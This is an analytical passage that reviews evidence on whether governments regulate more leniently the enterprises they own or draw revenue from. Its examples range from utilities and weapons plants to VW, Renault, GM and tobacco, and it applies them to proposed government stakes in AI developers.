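TVA was also a heavy polluter. In 1997 it generated 4.3% of American electricity but emitted 6.8% of the sulphur dioxide from power plants in the federal acid rain programme, according to figures collected in *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001). It therefore emitted over 50% more per unit of electricity than the national average, partly because it burned a lot of coal, as many private utilities did.

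Koppell objected mainly that Wilson and Rachal had looked only at public bodies, when private companies might be just as hard to regulate. He compared a few published case studies and found no dramatic differences between the two.

### Why public bodies might break more rules

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro turned Wilson and Rachal's question into a testable theory. They assume that the manager of a power plant or water utility obeys a rule if obeying costs less than breaking it.

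Public managers find it harder than private ones to comply with regulations, and they have less to lose by violating them. New equipment has the same price for everyone, but a private utility can usually pass the cost on to customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher charges or a bigger budget. A private company that pollutes may lose customers and investors as well as paying a fine, while a city water utility has no competitors. Public bodies are also more likely to win when they appeal to courts or legislators.

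Suppose that pollution equipment costs $1 million and the fine for going without it is $1.5 million. A private plant has a 60% chance of having to pay the fine and would also lose $300,000 in business, so breaking the rule would cost it $1.2 million on average, and its manager buys the equipment. A public plant has a 40% chance of having to pay and would lose no business, so breaking the rule would cost it $600,000 on average, and its manager would rather risk the fine. Having to ask the city council for money to buy the equipment gives the manager another reason not to buy it.

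Regulators make a similar calculation. Pollution does the same harm whoever owns the plant, but punishing a public body is less attractive. A fine comes out of the budget of a body that serves the same public as the regulator. Closure is rarely a believable threat, since nobody will shut down a city's only water supply. The regulator may also lose on appeal or sympathise with fellow public servants. In several of Davies and Probst's interviews, federal officials referred to another agency as "we".

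Some of these reasons would not apply to an AI developer in which the government owned shares. OpenAI does not need a council vote to pay for safety tests, and most of any fine would fall on private shareholders. If the government fined the company $100 million while owning 5% of it, the Treasury would collect $100 million and lose about $5 million on its shares. It would lose about $50 million if it owned half, and the fine would cancel out only if it owned the whole company. The closure problem could still apply in full, because a government that relies on a developer's models for defence cannot easily shut that developer down, whether or not it owns shares.

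### Violations and penalties in the federal records

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on two federal laws that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces with the states. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

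They compared public and private facilities after adjusting for differences such as size, past violations, state, year, and local poverty and unemployment. They compared penalties only among facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
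| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but mostly small in absolute terms. Both Clean Air Act gaps are about one percentage point in a given year. A typical public water utility would commit one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, not just power plants and hospitals, the gaps in violations were no longer statistically significant.

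Only the penalties show how regulators behaved, and the clear difference there is in fines. Regulators were about as likely to take some action against a public polluter as against a private one, but less likely to fine it. The gap in drinking water enforcement is harder to interpret. The 3% in the table is a difference of three percentage points, and the same estimate implies that the odds of formal action were about 22% lower for public utilities. That would be substantial, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

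Even the gap in fines is weak evidence that ownership makes a government lenient, because the government enforcing the law usually didn't own the plant. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and the federal government only 15, while state agencies did much of the enforcement. A state official who let a city's power plant off a fine was not protecting the state's own money. Sympathy between public servants, or fear of a fight with the mayor, would explain the leniency better. Critics of AI stakes worry about federal agencies reviewing companies in which the federal government owns shares, and the study contains few cases like that.

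Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. The policy brief *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) lists other possible remedies, including subsidies to help public bodies comply and different incentives for regulators.

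### Conflicting results from water utilities

An earlier study, Wallsten and Kosec's *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (2008), used data on every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that public or private ownership does not generally affect compliance with the Safe Drinking Water Act. Konisky and Teodoro replied in a footnote that the study does show several differences between public and private systems, and that its results broadly agree with theirs after accounting for differences in method.

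Later work has not settled the question. In 2020, Fu, Liu and Swallow examined more than two million violation records in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*. Like Konisky and Teodoro, they found that public systems commit more health violations, but they also found that private systems commit more monitoring violations, such as missing a required test or reporting it late. Many of the private systems that missed a sample never submitted it, and the researchers suspect that some private operators skip tests to avoid discovering a problem that would be expensive to fix. If so, part of the gap in recorded health violations exists only because public utilities test more reliably.

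System size may explain some of the disagreement. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* reports that private systems generally do worse than public ones, especially at following procedures, but that the gap gradually disappears as systems get larger. Konisky and Teodoro left out small systems, where private owners seem to perform worst.

### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

The American nuclear weapons programme is a much more extreme case, because the Department of Energy owned the plants, needed their output and enforced most of the nuclear safety rules inside them. The department inherited this arrangement from the Atomic Energy Commission, and private contractors ran the plants. Davies and Probst call the sites the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. A federal group estimated in 1995 that cleaning up the weapons sites on the national priority list would cost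 $200 billion to $350 billion over 75 years.

For years the US Department of Energy maintained that federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons work. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Rockwell, the contractor that had run the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged none of the department's officials.

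In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that investigates the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and publishes recommendations. The energy secretary must respond to them publicly but may reject them, and the board cannot fine the department or close a plant.

States tried to impose their own penalties. In 1986 Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald. The state sought $250,000 in penalties, according to ELR's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). The department claimed sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent.

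The Supreme Court sided with the department in April 1992. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the department had to obey the pollution laws, and a court could fine it for defying an order to stop. But Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of the Clean Water Act or the hazardous waste law. Ohio argued that federal plants would never comply without such fines. The Supreme Court answered that fines for defying an order could be just as expensive. But those fines start only after someone has sued the agency and won, so until then an agency could pollute without risking a penalty from the state.

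Congress changed the law within six months through the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which let states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules but kept their immunity under the Clean Water Act.

The EPA could not take the Department of Energy to court either. American courts hear only genuine disputes between opposing parties, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1949 that two parts of the federal government can have such a dispute. But the Justice Department, which represents most agencies in court, has refused since the Reagan administration to let them sue each other. It argues that the president is in charge of them all and should settle their disagreements. TVA and the Postal Service are exceptions because they have their own lawyers.

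The EPA can still issue orders and penalties under many environmental laws without going to court, and an agency that receives one cannot sue to overturn it. In theory this gives the EPA more power, but some officials told Davies and Probst that the EPA is "toothless" without the threat of a lawsuit. A polluting agency can also turn to Congress. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about a penalty against an Army base in his state, added a clause to a spending bill barring the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties without specific approval from Congress.

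Few of these legal obstacles would protect an AI company with a government shareholder. OpenAI would still be a private corporation, and the Justice Department could sue it on behalf of any agency. The weapons plants are a closer precedent for plans like Aschenbrenner's, in which the government itself would lead the development of superintelligence. A department racing China to build it would have some of the same reasons to put production first. But the effects of self-regulation at the weapons plants are hard to separate from those of Cold War secrecy and urgency. The plants might have been run carelessly under an outside regulator too.

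### Companies with both state and private shareholders

Most of the facilities described so far had no private shareholders. City councils and federal departments ran them or hired contractors to run them. In a listed AI developer, private investors would supply most of the capital, and directors could face lawsuits for ignoring the law. This difference is the main reason to be careful about applying the evidence from utilities and weapons facilities to a minority government stake.

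Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, studied companies more like that, using data on 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. They counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of the votes or freely traded shares. They measured environmental performance with a commercial rating that scores each company from 0 to 100 against others in its industry.

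State-owned companies scored 3.3 points higher than similar private ones. They also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets, although only about half of the data included emissions. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, state-owned companies' scores rose about three points more than those of other companies, and this difference was larger for utilities. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that governments push the companies they own to respond to public concern.

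This partly supports Sanders's view that a public owner can make a company behave better. The advantage was larger in countries with weak environmental regulation, where public ownership may have partly substituted for regulation. But the ratings rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so high ratings may reflect good reporting as well as good conduct. They also don't measure how regulators treated the companies.

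Hsu and colleagues found the benefit when domestic governments held the shares directly, but not when sovereign wealth funds or foreign governments did. The researchers suggest that wealth funds care more about financial returns. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund would hold only 5% of each developer, far below the study's 25% threshold, so these results give little reason to expect the fund to make the companies more careful.

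## Carmakers part-owned by the governments that tested them

Volkswagen (VW), Renault and General Motors (GM) have each had both government and private shareholders, as an AI developer would if a government took a stake in it. Their histories offer some evidence on how regulators treat such companies, but the governments held about 20% to 61% of the shares, and OpenAI's offer is for 5%.

### Volkswagen and Lower Saxony

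In 2015 the German state of Lower Saxony owned more than 59 million ordinary VW shares, according to a question opposition politicians put to the state government (Bode, König and colleagues, 2015, *Was heißt absolute, schonungs- und rückhaltlose Aufklärung*). That gave it just over 20% of the votes. It was entitled to only about 12% of the profits, because VW also issues non-voting shares. A 1960 law requires a majority of more than 80% for VW's biggest decisions, so the state can block them on its own. The state premier, Stephan Weil, and one of his ministers sat on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees VW's managers.

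Lower Saxony did not test the cars, however. A federal authority approved them, and the federal government owned no VW shares. Approval depended on a laboratory test with a fixed driving pattern. VW's software could recognise the pattern, so the cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Germany had warnings that the tests were weak. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that 15 new diesel cars from several makers emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides in real driving. Fortune's *Dieselgate* (2015) quoted a complaint that the lack of effective measures was "due to pressure from the auto industry".

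American researchers and regulators caught VW. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the same research group, drove two VW models fitted with measuring equipment and published the results in May 2014. Regulators in California and at the EPA then pressed the company for an explanation. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *German governor* recounts that VW admitted the deception to them on 3 September 2015. The EPA made it public on 18 September.

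Despite his board seat, Weil heard about it on the television news the next evening. The state government confirmed this in a written answer, Niedersächsischer Landtag's *18. oder 19. September, Presse, Agenturmeldungen, Tagesschau, Medien, Fernsehberichte oder Pressespiegel*. This casts some doubt on Sanders's hope that public directors would give the government inside knowledge of dangerous conduct.

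Weil's response to the scandal also raised doubts about his independence from the company. Before he spoke to the state parliament about it in October 2015, his office sent the draft speech to VW's chief lobbyist and lawyers, which it confirmed to DW (*Weil says VW vetted Dieselgate speech*, 2017). A VW employee told the newspaper Bild am Sonntag that the company "rewrote and watered down" the text, according to The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017). Weil's office denied that he had softened his criticism. It said it had wanted to avoid legal or factual errors while lawsuits were pending in the United States, Fox Business' *German governor defends asking VW to vet speech on automaker* reported. In the speech, Weil still called VW's late confession "another serious mistake". He later gave the company three months to account fully for the fraud, according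 to Fin24's *VW given deadline to come clean*.

The United States penalized VW far more heavily than Germany did. In January 2017, VW agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 cars, or about $7,300 a car. It had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mainly to buy cars back. In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig, Lower Saxony, fined VW €1 billion over 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 a car. German law limited the punitive part to €5 million, and the other €995 million recovered some of VW's gains.

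Lower Saxony's shares are a poor explanation for the low German figure, because the fine went into the state's own budget. The state owned 12% of the company, so it bore about €120 million of the €1 billion fine but collected all of it, and a larger fine would have made it richer. Concern about jobs is a likelier reason for caution. In April 2016, *Unterrichtung des Niedersächsischen Landtages zu aktuellen Entwicklungen bei Volkswagen* (Weil, 2016) described VW as by far the state's most important company.

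Prosecutors in states that owned no carmaker shares imposed larger fines per car. In Munich they fined VW's subsidiary Audi €800 million over 4.9 million cars, about €163 each. In Stuttgart they fined Daimler, the maker of Mercedes, €870 million over about 680,000 cars, nearly €1,300 each. This is consistent with the suspicion that governments are more lenient with companies they part-own. But the difference may also reflect profits, because most of each fine recovered the company's gains, and Audi and Mercedes cars are more profitable than ordinary Volkswagens. In October 2015 the federal authority ordered VW to recall 2.4 million cars, but it let Daimler and Opel, neither of which had a German state shareholder, start with voluntary recalls.

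### Renault and the French state

The French national government owned shares in Renault, a carmaker it regulated. In April 2015, five months before the VW scandal, it raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% to secure extra voting rights. After the scandal, the environment minister, Ségolène Royal, set up a commission to test diesel cars sold in France. The commission published its report on a Friday afternoon in late July 2016, as the country left for its summer holidays. Transport & Environment's *French government told to handover data after Renault ‘cover up’ claims* treats the timing as an attempt to hide the findings.

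The report disclosed that some models emitted nine to eleven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Three of the commission's 17 members then said the report had left out an important detail about the Renault Captur, according to The Irish Times' *Renault emissions discrepancy omitted from inquiry report*. The Captur has a trap that stores nitrogen oxides and needs regular cleaning. Gardner Business Media's *French Report on Renault Diesel Tests Omitted Key Details* explains that the car cleaned its trap five times in quick succession while technicians prepared it for the test. The car therefore started the test with a clean trap, which it did not have in normal driving.

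The three members had no proof that Renault used illegal software and wanted further investigation. Renault denied cheating. The environment ministry denied hiding anything and said it had consolidated the members' comments. But one official told the newspaper that the government was "sensitive to the brand image of the companies it has invested in". The official named the investment as a reason for the government's concern, which is unusually direct evidence for critics of state ownership. It does not prove that anyone removed the detail about the Captur because of that concern.

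Another part of the same government was much tougher. In January 2016 investigators from the state's anti-fraud office raided Renault, and the news cut its share price by as much as 20% in a day, according to Fortune's *Renault's shares tank after emissions probe raids* (2016). Renault was then worth around €25 billion, so the state's holding briefly lost about €1 billion on paper. In a November 2016 report, the office accused Renault of deceiving consumers, according to The Connexion's *Renault in emissions test fix report*. Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation in January 2017, and GoAuto's *Renault hit with emissions cheating allegations* reports that three magistrates took charge of it.

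The anti-fraud office belongs to the economy ministry, which also houses the agency that manages the state's shares. The office's officials could search premises and refer cases to prosecutors, while Royal's commission could only advise and the ministry controlled its final text. In 2021 magistrates placed Renault, VW, Peugeot, Citroën and Fiat Chrysler under formal investigation. The government had also bought 14% of Peugeot's parent company in 2014, so there was no large French carmaker without a state shareholder to compare with Renault.

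### General Motors and the US Treasury

The federal government began lending to GM in December 2008 and took about 60% of the restructured company in July 2009. In *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009), the U.S. Department of the Treasury promised to manage the stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner". It chose most of the initial directors, but said that no government employee would sit on the board and that it would vote only on major matters such as elections of directors and mergers.

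The Congressional Oversight Panel, chaired by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, wanted more distance between the government and the carmakers. Its report *The Use of TARP Funds* (2009) advised the Treasury to consider putting its shares in an independent trust, as the government had done with its stake in AIG. The Treasury kept the shares and sold the last of them in December 2013, at a loss of about $10 billion.

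GM had meanwhile sold millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, had missed the defect for a decade. Manufacturers start virtually all American recalls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*, but an NHTSA investigation often prompts them. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), from the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, allows readers to compare the agency's decisions with the government's financial interest.

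| Date | What NHTSA did | Government's interest in GM |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Declined to investigate air bags that failed to open, despite four deaths | None |
| 2008 | Did not replace the employee monitoring the problem, who had left | None until the December loans |
| April 2009 | Requested a special crash investigation, then did not follow it up | Lender |
| February 2010 | Two employees read the crash findings and reported nothing | 61% owner |
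| 2010 | Considered reopening the 2007 proposal and decided against it | Majority owner until November |
| 2012–2013 | Read one of 13 relevant reports from GM | Minority owner, selling its shares |

The most important refusal came more than a year before the government lent GM any money, and the later failures look much like the earlier ones. In 2007 a state trooper's report had named the switch as a possible cause of a fatal crash, but the two NHTSA employees who reviewed it did not note the link. In 2012 GM started sending reports in a newer word-processing format that the agency's software could not read, and nobody noticed. The employees who screened air-bag complaints had no training in air bags.

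One possible sign of favouritism in the audit is that, in the year or so before the recall, the agency's first screener passed on only 27 of 926 complaints about the affected cars, or 3%, compared with about 10% of complaints in general. But this screener gave engine problems low priority whoever made the car, and many owners would have reported the defect as a stalling engine. The agency did not record its reasons for rejecting complaints before 2013, so nobody can check whether the rate fell when the Treasury became an owner.

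Critics also point out that the recall came two months after the Treasury sold its last shares (The Federalist, *GM Sure Recalled A Lot Of Cars*, 2014). Evidence about the switch could also explain the timing. In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in a Chevrolet Cobalt showed that GM had quietly changed the switch in later models. A consultant hired by GM confirmed the change that autumn, which made it hard for the company to delay a recall.

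The government's rescue gave GM clearer protection in the courts. Steinzor (2015) describes how GM used a liability shield from its 2009 bankruptcy against many injured customers, leaving them with claims against the old company, which had almost no assets. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the shield did not cover many of the ignition-switch claims because GM had not told owners about the defect. The shield came from the terms of the rescue, so a government could grant one without buying shares.

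### Whether GM got better treatment than Toyota

In early 2010 NHTSA was pursuing Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told a House subcommittee that owners should stop driving them, but withdrew the advice the same day. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* cites his statement as evidence that the government attacked a competitor of General Motors, which it partly owned. Toyota paid more than $30 million in fines for reporting defects late, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *NHTSA doesn't analyze its recall data to ID worst car manufacturers*. Also in 2010, NHTSA told a congressman that it had "insufficient evidence" to investigate stalling in GM's Cobalts, according to The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014).

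The contrast is real, but the two defects had received very different publicity. A Toyota-built Lexus had crashed near San Diego in August 2009, killing four people, and news programs repeatedly played the emergency call from the car. No such event drew attention to GM's switch. NHTSA had also been lenient with Toyota in earlier years. The New York Times (2014) described off-the-record talks between agency staff and a former colleague who had gone to work for Toyota.

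Toyota later paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case, and GM paid $900 million to settle one in 2015. Both settlements came after the Treasury had sold its GM shares, so they do not show how prosecutors would have treated GM while the government owned shares in it.

No published study appears to have statistically compared NHTSA's treatment of the two companies. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) assembled data that could support such a study, covering the agency's defect investigations from 2009 to 2021. The data could also be used to compare the agency's treatment of GM before and after the Treasury's exit in 2013, but they start too late to show how it treated GM before the rescue.

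In a 2010 survey reported in The Truth About Cars' *Poll*, 48% of Americans saw a conflict of interest in the government regulating GM's and Chrysler's competitors, but only 25% thought officials were criticising Toyota to help GM.

### Leniency without a government shareholder

Regulators were often no stricter with carmakers that had no state shareholder, which suggests that government ownership was not the main cause of leniency. The 2015 audit describes a manufacturer, since identified as Honda, that left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports. NHTSA staff asked about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no action until the company confessed in October 2014.

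In *France the latest government protecting national carmakers in Dieselgate probes*, the campaign group Transport & Environment called France only the most recent offender. Italy owned no shares in Fiat, yet it defended the company against German officials' accusations of cheating. The European Commission opened proceedings against Italy in 2017 for failing to act. It had already opened proceedings against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for not penalising VW, though none of those national governments owned VW shares.

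Lobbying explains some leniency that government ownership cannot. *Lobbying and Product Recalls* (Singh and Grewal, 2023) found, using nine years of American data, that carmakers which spent more on lobbying had fewer recalls, both voluntary and ordered. Its statistical method was meant to separate the effect of lobbying from the tendency of troubled companies to lobby more. An earlier version of the work, *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (Singh, 2021), estimated that about $417,000 in extra lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall. Media coverage weakened the effect, which may help explain why Toyota's influence did not protect it in 2010.

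The desire to protect national champions and their jobs can also explain why Italy defended Fiat and Germany was slow to act against VW. The European testing system made such protection easier. Once one country approved a model, the carmaker could sell it across the EU, and only that country could withdraw the approval. Because carmakers could choose which country approved a model, a strict authority risked losing business to a more lenient one.

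The American regulators who exposed VW held no shares in the company and had few domestic jobs to protect, since American carmakers sold few diesel cars. They also had stricter limits and stronger legal powers. As this case shows, a foreign regulator can expose what a company's home government has missed or tolerated, although the offending cars had been on American roads for about seven years when VW confessed. A foreign AI regulator could do the same only if it could test the model itself, and a harmful release might do its damage before the tests were finished.

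## Whether dependence on revenue is enough to soften regulation

If revenue alone makes governments lenient, taxing AI companies instead of owning part of them would leave much of the conflict of interest in place, because the federal tax claim on OpenAI could already be worth several times as much as a 5% stake. People who prefer a tax assume that owning shares compromises a regulator in a way that collecting revenue does not. Tobacco, gambling and alcohol offer long records of fiscal dependence, in which a government's budget relies on an industry it also regulates.

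### The 1998 tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 American states settled with the largest cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. The companies accepted limits on their marketing, including a ban on cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, and agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely. The states received no shares, but the size of the payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold.

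Wynn and Drilias (2019) explain in *Tobacco Settlement and Securitization and Repurchase Transactions* that the settlement sets a base payment for each year, raises it by at least 3% a year for inflation, and then reduces it as cigarette shipments fall below their 1997 level. For 2017, the inflation adjustment raised the base from $8.1 billion to about $14.1 billion. The companies shipped 210 billion cigarettes that year, compared with 476 billion in 1997. That cut the payment by 55.9%, or nearly $8 billion, to about $6.2 billion before other deductions.

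Many states and cities sold their right to future payments to specially created companies, which issued bonds to raise the cash immediately. New York City did this when it was close to its debt limit and might have had to cut its construction programme, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*. The market for these bonds grew to $80 billion. The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026) explains that investors took on the risk that smoking would fall. It fell much faster than they had expected, and one batch of bonds has now defaulted.

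States that issued the bonds tended to spend less on anti-smoking programmes than states that did not, although selling the payments should have reduced the conflict of interest, because a state that has sold them loses nothing more when people quit smoking. The bonds may not be the cause, since a state short of money has reason both to borrow and to cut programmes. A state still planning a bond sale also needs investors to believe that the cigarette companies will keep paying.

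### Why 37 states backed Philip Morris

In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if it lost. Philip Morris told the states that it could not afford the bond and might miss its next settlement payment (Myers 2003, *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments*).

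Philip Morris's payment to the states, about $2.5 billion, was due on 15 April. The attorneys general of 37 states asked Byron to lower the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reported their argument that the bond threatened the states' "vital interests". Many states had already included the money in their budgets. The attorneys general also told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment, so they were defending the states' income more than the company.

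Byron cut the bond to a $6 billion note plus $800 million in deposits, and Philip Morris said it would pay the states on time. He reinstated the full bond in August, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Judge Reinstates $12 Billion Bond for Philip Morris Appeal*. The Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again in September and threw out the whole judgment in 2005.

The attorneys general stressed the health programmes that the payments supported. But according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…*, the states had put only 4% of that year's settlement money into preventing smoking.

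The amount at stake does not explain which states signed. California had the most to lose, $330.7 million, and was about to sell $2 billion of tobacco bonds, but it refused to sign. Oklahoma's attorney general led the effort with $27 million at stake. Maine expected $20 million and did not sign because its attorney general doubted that the company was unable to pay, according to the Bangor Daily News.

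States also helped the companies by changing the law. Florida capped appeal bonds for punitive damages in class actions at $100 million in 2000, shortly before a jury ordered the tobacco industry to pay $145 billion. California had refused to sign the brief, but later in 2003 it passed a $150 million limit for companies that had joined the settlement. Most states now limit appeal bonds. The sponsors of a proposed limit in Illinois said they were worried about losing settlement payments, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Illinois Legislators Should Reject Bill to Grant Special Legal Protection*.

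The same states still acted to reduce smoking in general. They raised cigarette taxes, and many banned smoking in restaurants and bars. By 2024 almost 12% of American adults smoked, down from 21% in 2005, and the yearly settlement payments had fallen to a record low of $5.8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Riskiest Tobacco Bonds Slide as a Drop in Smoking Hits Payments* (2024). A higher cigarette tax usually raises money even though it reduces smoking, so the treasury and the health department can both support it. But the states protected Philip Morris when they feared it would go bankrupt.

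Even if it owned no shares, a government that depended on taxes from AI companies might be tempted to shield a developer from lawsuits after a disaster, because a large enough judgment would end the developer's tax payments. It might do this while still enforcing ordinary safety rules.

### States that sell lottery tickets

Forty-five American states run lotteries. Each state promotes and supervises its own lottery and forbids private competitors. In 1975, Congress exempted state lotteries from its ban on broadcasting lottery advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission's rules against misleading advertising do not apply to them either, because the commission has no authority over states.

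New Jersey holds private casinos to a standard that its own lottery does not meet. Their slot machines must return at least 83% of the money staked, while the lottery returns roughly 60%. The comparison is imperfect because slot players bet their winnings repeatedly, so they can lose more in an evening than the percentage suggests. In 2017 the state transferred the lottery to its public pension funds for 30 years and valued it at about $13.5 billion. Anything that reduces ticket sales now leaves those pensions with less money.

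Lotteries also depend on a small number of heavy players. The economists Charles Clotfelter, Philip Cook and their colleagues reported to a federal commission in 1999 that the top 5% of players accounted for 54% of sales. People who had not finished high school spent about four times as much as college graduates. A state that persuaded its heaviest players to cut back could therefore lose a large part of its lottery income.

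Because the states run these lotteries themselves, we cannot use them to separate the effect of revenue from that of ownership. Sports betting is a better test because most states have legalised betting with private companies since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, and they tax these companies but do not own them. The companies also advertise heavily. Revenue may explain why states allow this advertising, but the companies also lobby, and the First Amendment limits how far a state can restrict advertising for a legal product.

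### Governments that own cigarette companies

Seventeen countries and Taiwan hold stakes in tobacco companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). Public-health researchers disagree about whether this is always harmful. Some think that a government that profits from cigarettes will never do enough to stop people smoking. Others blame how governments organise their roles, especially when one ministry both manages the company and makes health policy. A few see an opportunity, since a state that owns a tobacco company can tell it to sell less.

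In China the tobacco regulator and the state tobacco company are essentially one organisation. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration makes the strategic decisions and China National Tobacco Corporation carries them out, according to Tobacco Tactics' *China National Tobacco Corporation*. The administration is also responsible for tobacco control. In March 2026 the Communist Party chose Yao Laiying, a deputy head of the national tax agency, to lead it, according to Caixin's *China Appoints Taxation Veteran to Head State Tobacco Monopoly* (2026).

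China's tobacco industry generated a record 1.65 trillion yuan ($243.5 billion) in taxes and profits in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *China has the most smokers in the world*), and Beijing has not raised the cigarette tax since 2015. The Examination reports that China has routinely sent three or more employees of the state tobacco company to meetings on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The government also let the company weaken the treaty's Chinese translation.

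The company's interest in selling cigarettes and its place inside the government explain why China has left the tax unchanged for so long better than revenue alone does, because a higher tax would probably bring in more money. The industry employed 510,000 people in 2014, according to the State Council's *State Tobacco Monopoly Administration* (2014). Until 2018, the ministry that oversees the monopoly also led China's work on the treaty. The health commission then took over, but cigarette sales in China were higher in 2023 than in 2018, while worldwide sales had declined.

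Japan Tobacco is a closer parallel to a government stake in an AI developer, because it is a listed company with many private shareholders. The finance minister holds 37.55% of its shares, not counting those the company itself owns, according to Japan Tobacco's *Integrated Report 2026* (2026). The law requires the state to keep at least a third. The company also needs the minister's approval for its directors and the retail price of its cigarettes.

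Japan Tobacco's 2025 dividend of ¥234 a share brought Japan's government about ¥156 billion, or a little under $1 billion. Tobacco taxes bring in roughly ¥2 trillion a year, nearly 13 times as much. If a higher tax moved ¥100 of profit from Japan Tobacco to the treasury, the state would gain ¥100 in tax and lose less than ¥38 on its shares. This helps explain why the government could raise tobacco taxes in April 2026 to pay for defence. Planned increases through 2029 should add about ¥212 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Squeezes Dwindling Ranks of Smokers to Fund Defense Plans* (2026).

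Japanese officials have helped Japan Tobacco sell cigarettes abroad, where other governments collect the taxes. The Examination reports that Japan's foreign ministry complained about a tax increase in Bangladesh that affected the company. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), produced by campaigners at Global Tobacco Index, reports that ambassadors promoted the company's business in Bangladesh, Egypt and Indonesia. Diplomats also promote companies in which their governments own no shares, so this is only modest evidence that the government's stake matters.

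The Japanese government also relies on Japan Tobacco's dividends to fund industrial investment. In November 2026 Russia placed the company's Russian subsidiaries under local management, and the company forecast a record loss of ¥724 billion, according to *Japan Tobacco's Record Loss Seen Impacting Japan's Finances* (2026). Tokyo demanded that Russia release the seized assets.

Thailand's finance ministry manages the state tobacco company, but a committee led by the health ministry makes tobacco policy without the company's involvement. Thailand raised cigarette taxes and required plain packs with graphic warnings. The state company's sales halved between 2013 and 2022. Smoking fell by less, because some of the company's customers switched to Philip Morris International after a 2017 tax change. The Thai case supports separating the state's roles as owner and regulator, but the Southeast Asia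 Tobacco Control Alliance also credits political will, which China may lack even if it separates those roles.

Scott Hogg, a doctor who co-wrote one of the few academic papers on state tobacco companies, told The Examination that a public monopoly with a health mandate could reduce smoking. No government has run a tobacco company primarily for that purpose, but several have tried this approach with alcohol.

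### Why Nordic liquor monopolies hold back sales

Alcohol sales usually rise when a state gives up its liquor shops, which suggests that owning the seller does not always make a government promote the product. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* recounts that a group working with the US Centers for Disease Control reviewed 17 studies of 12 privatisations. The median increase in sales per person was 44.4%, and the results ranged from no change to an increase of 305%.

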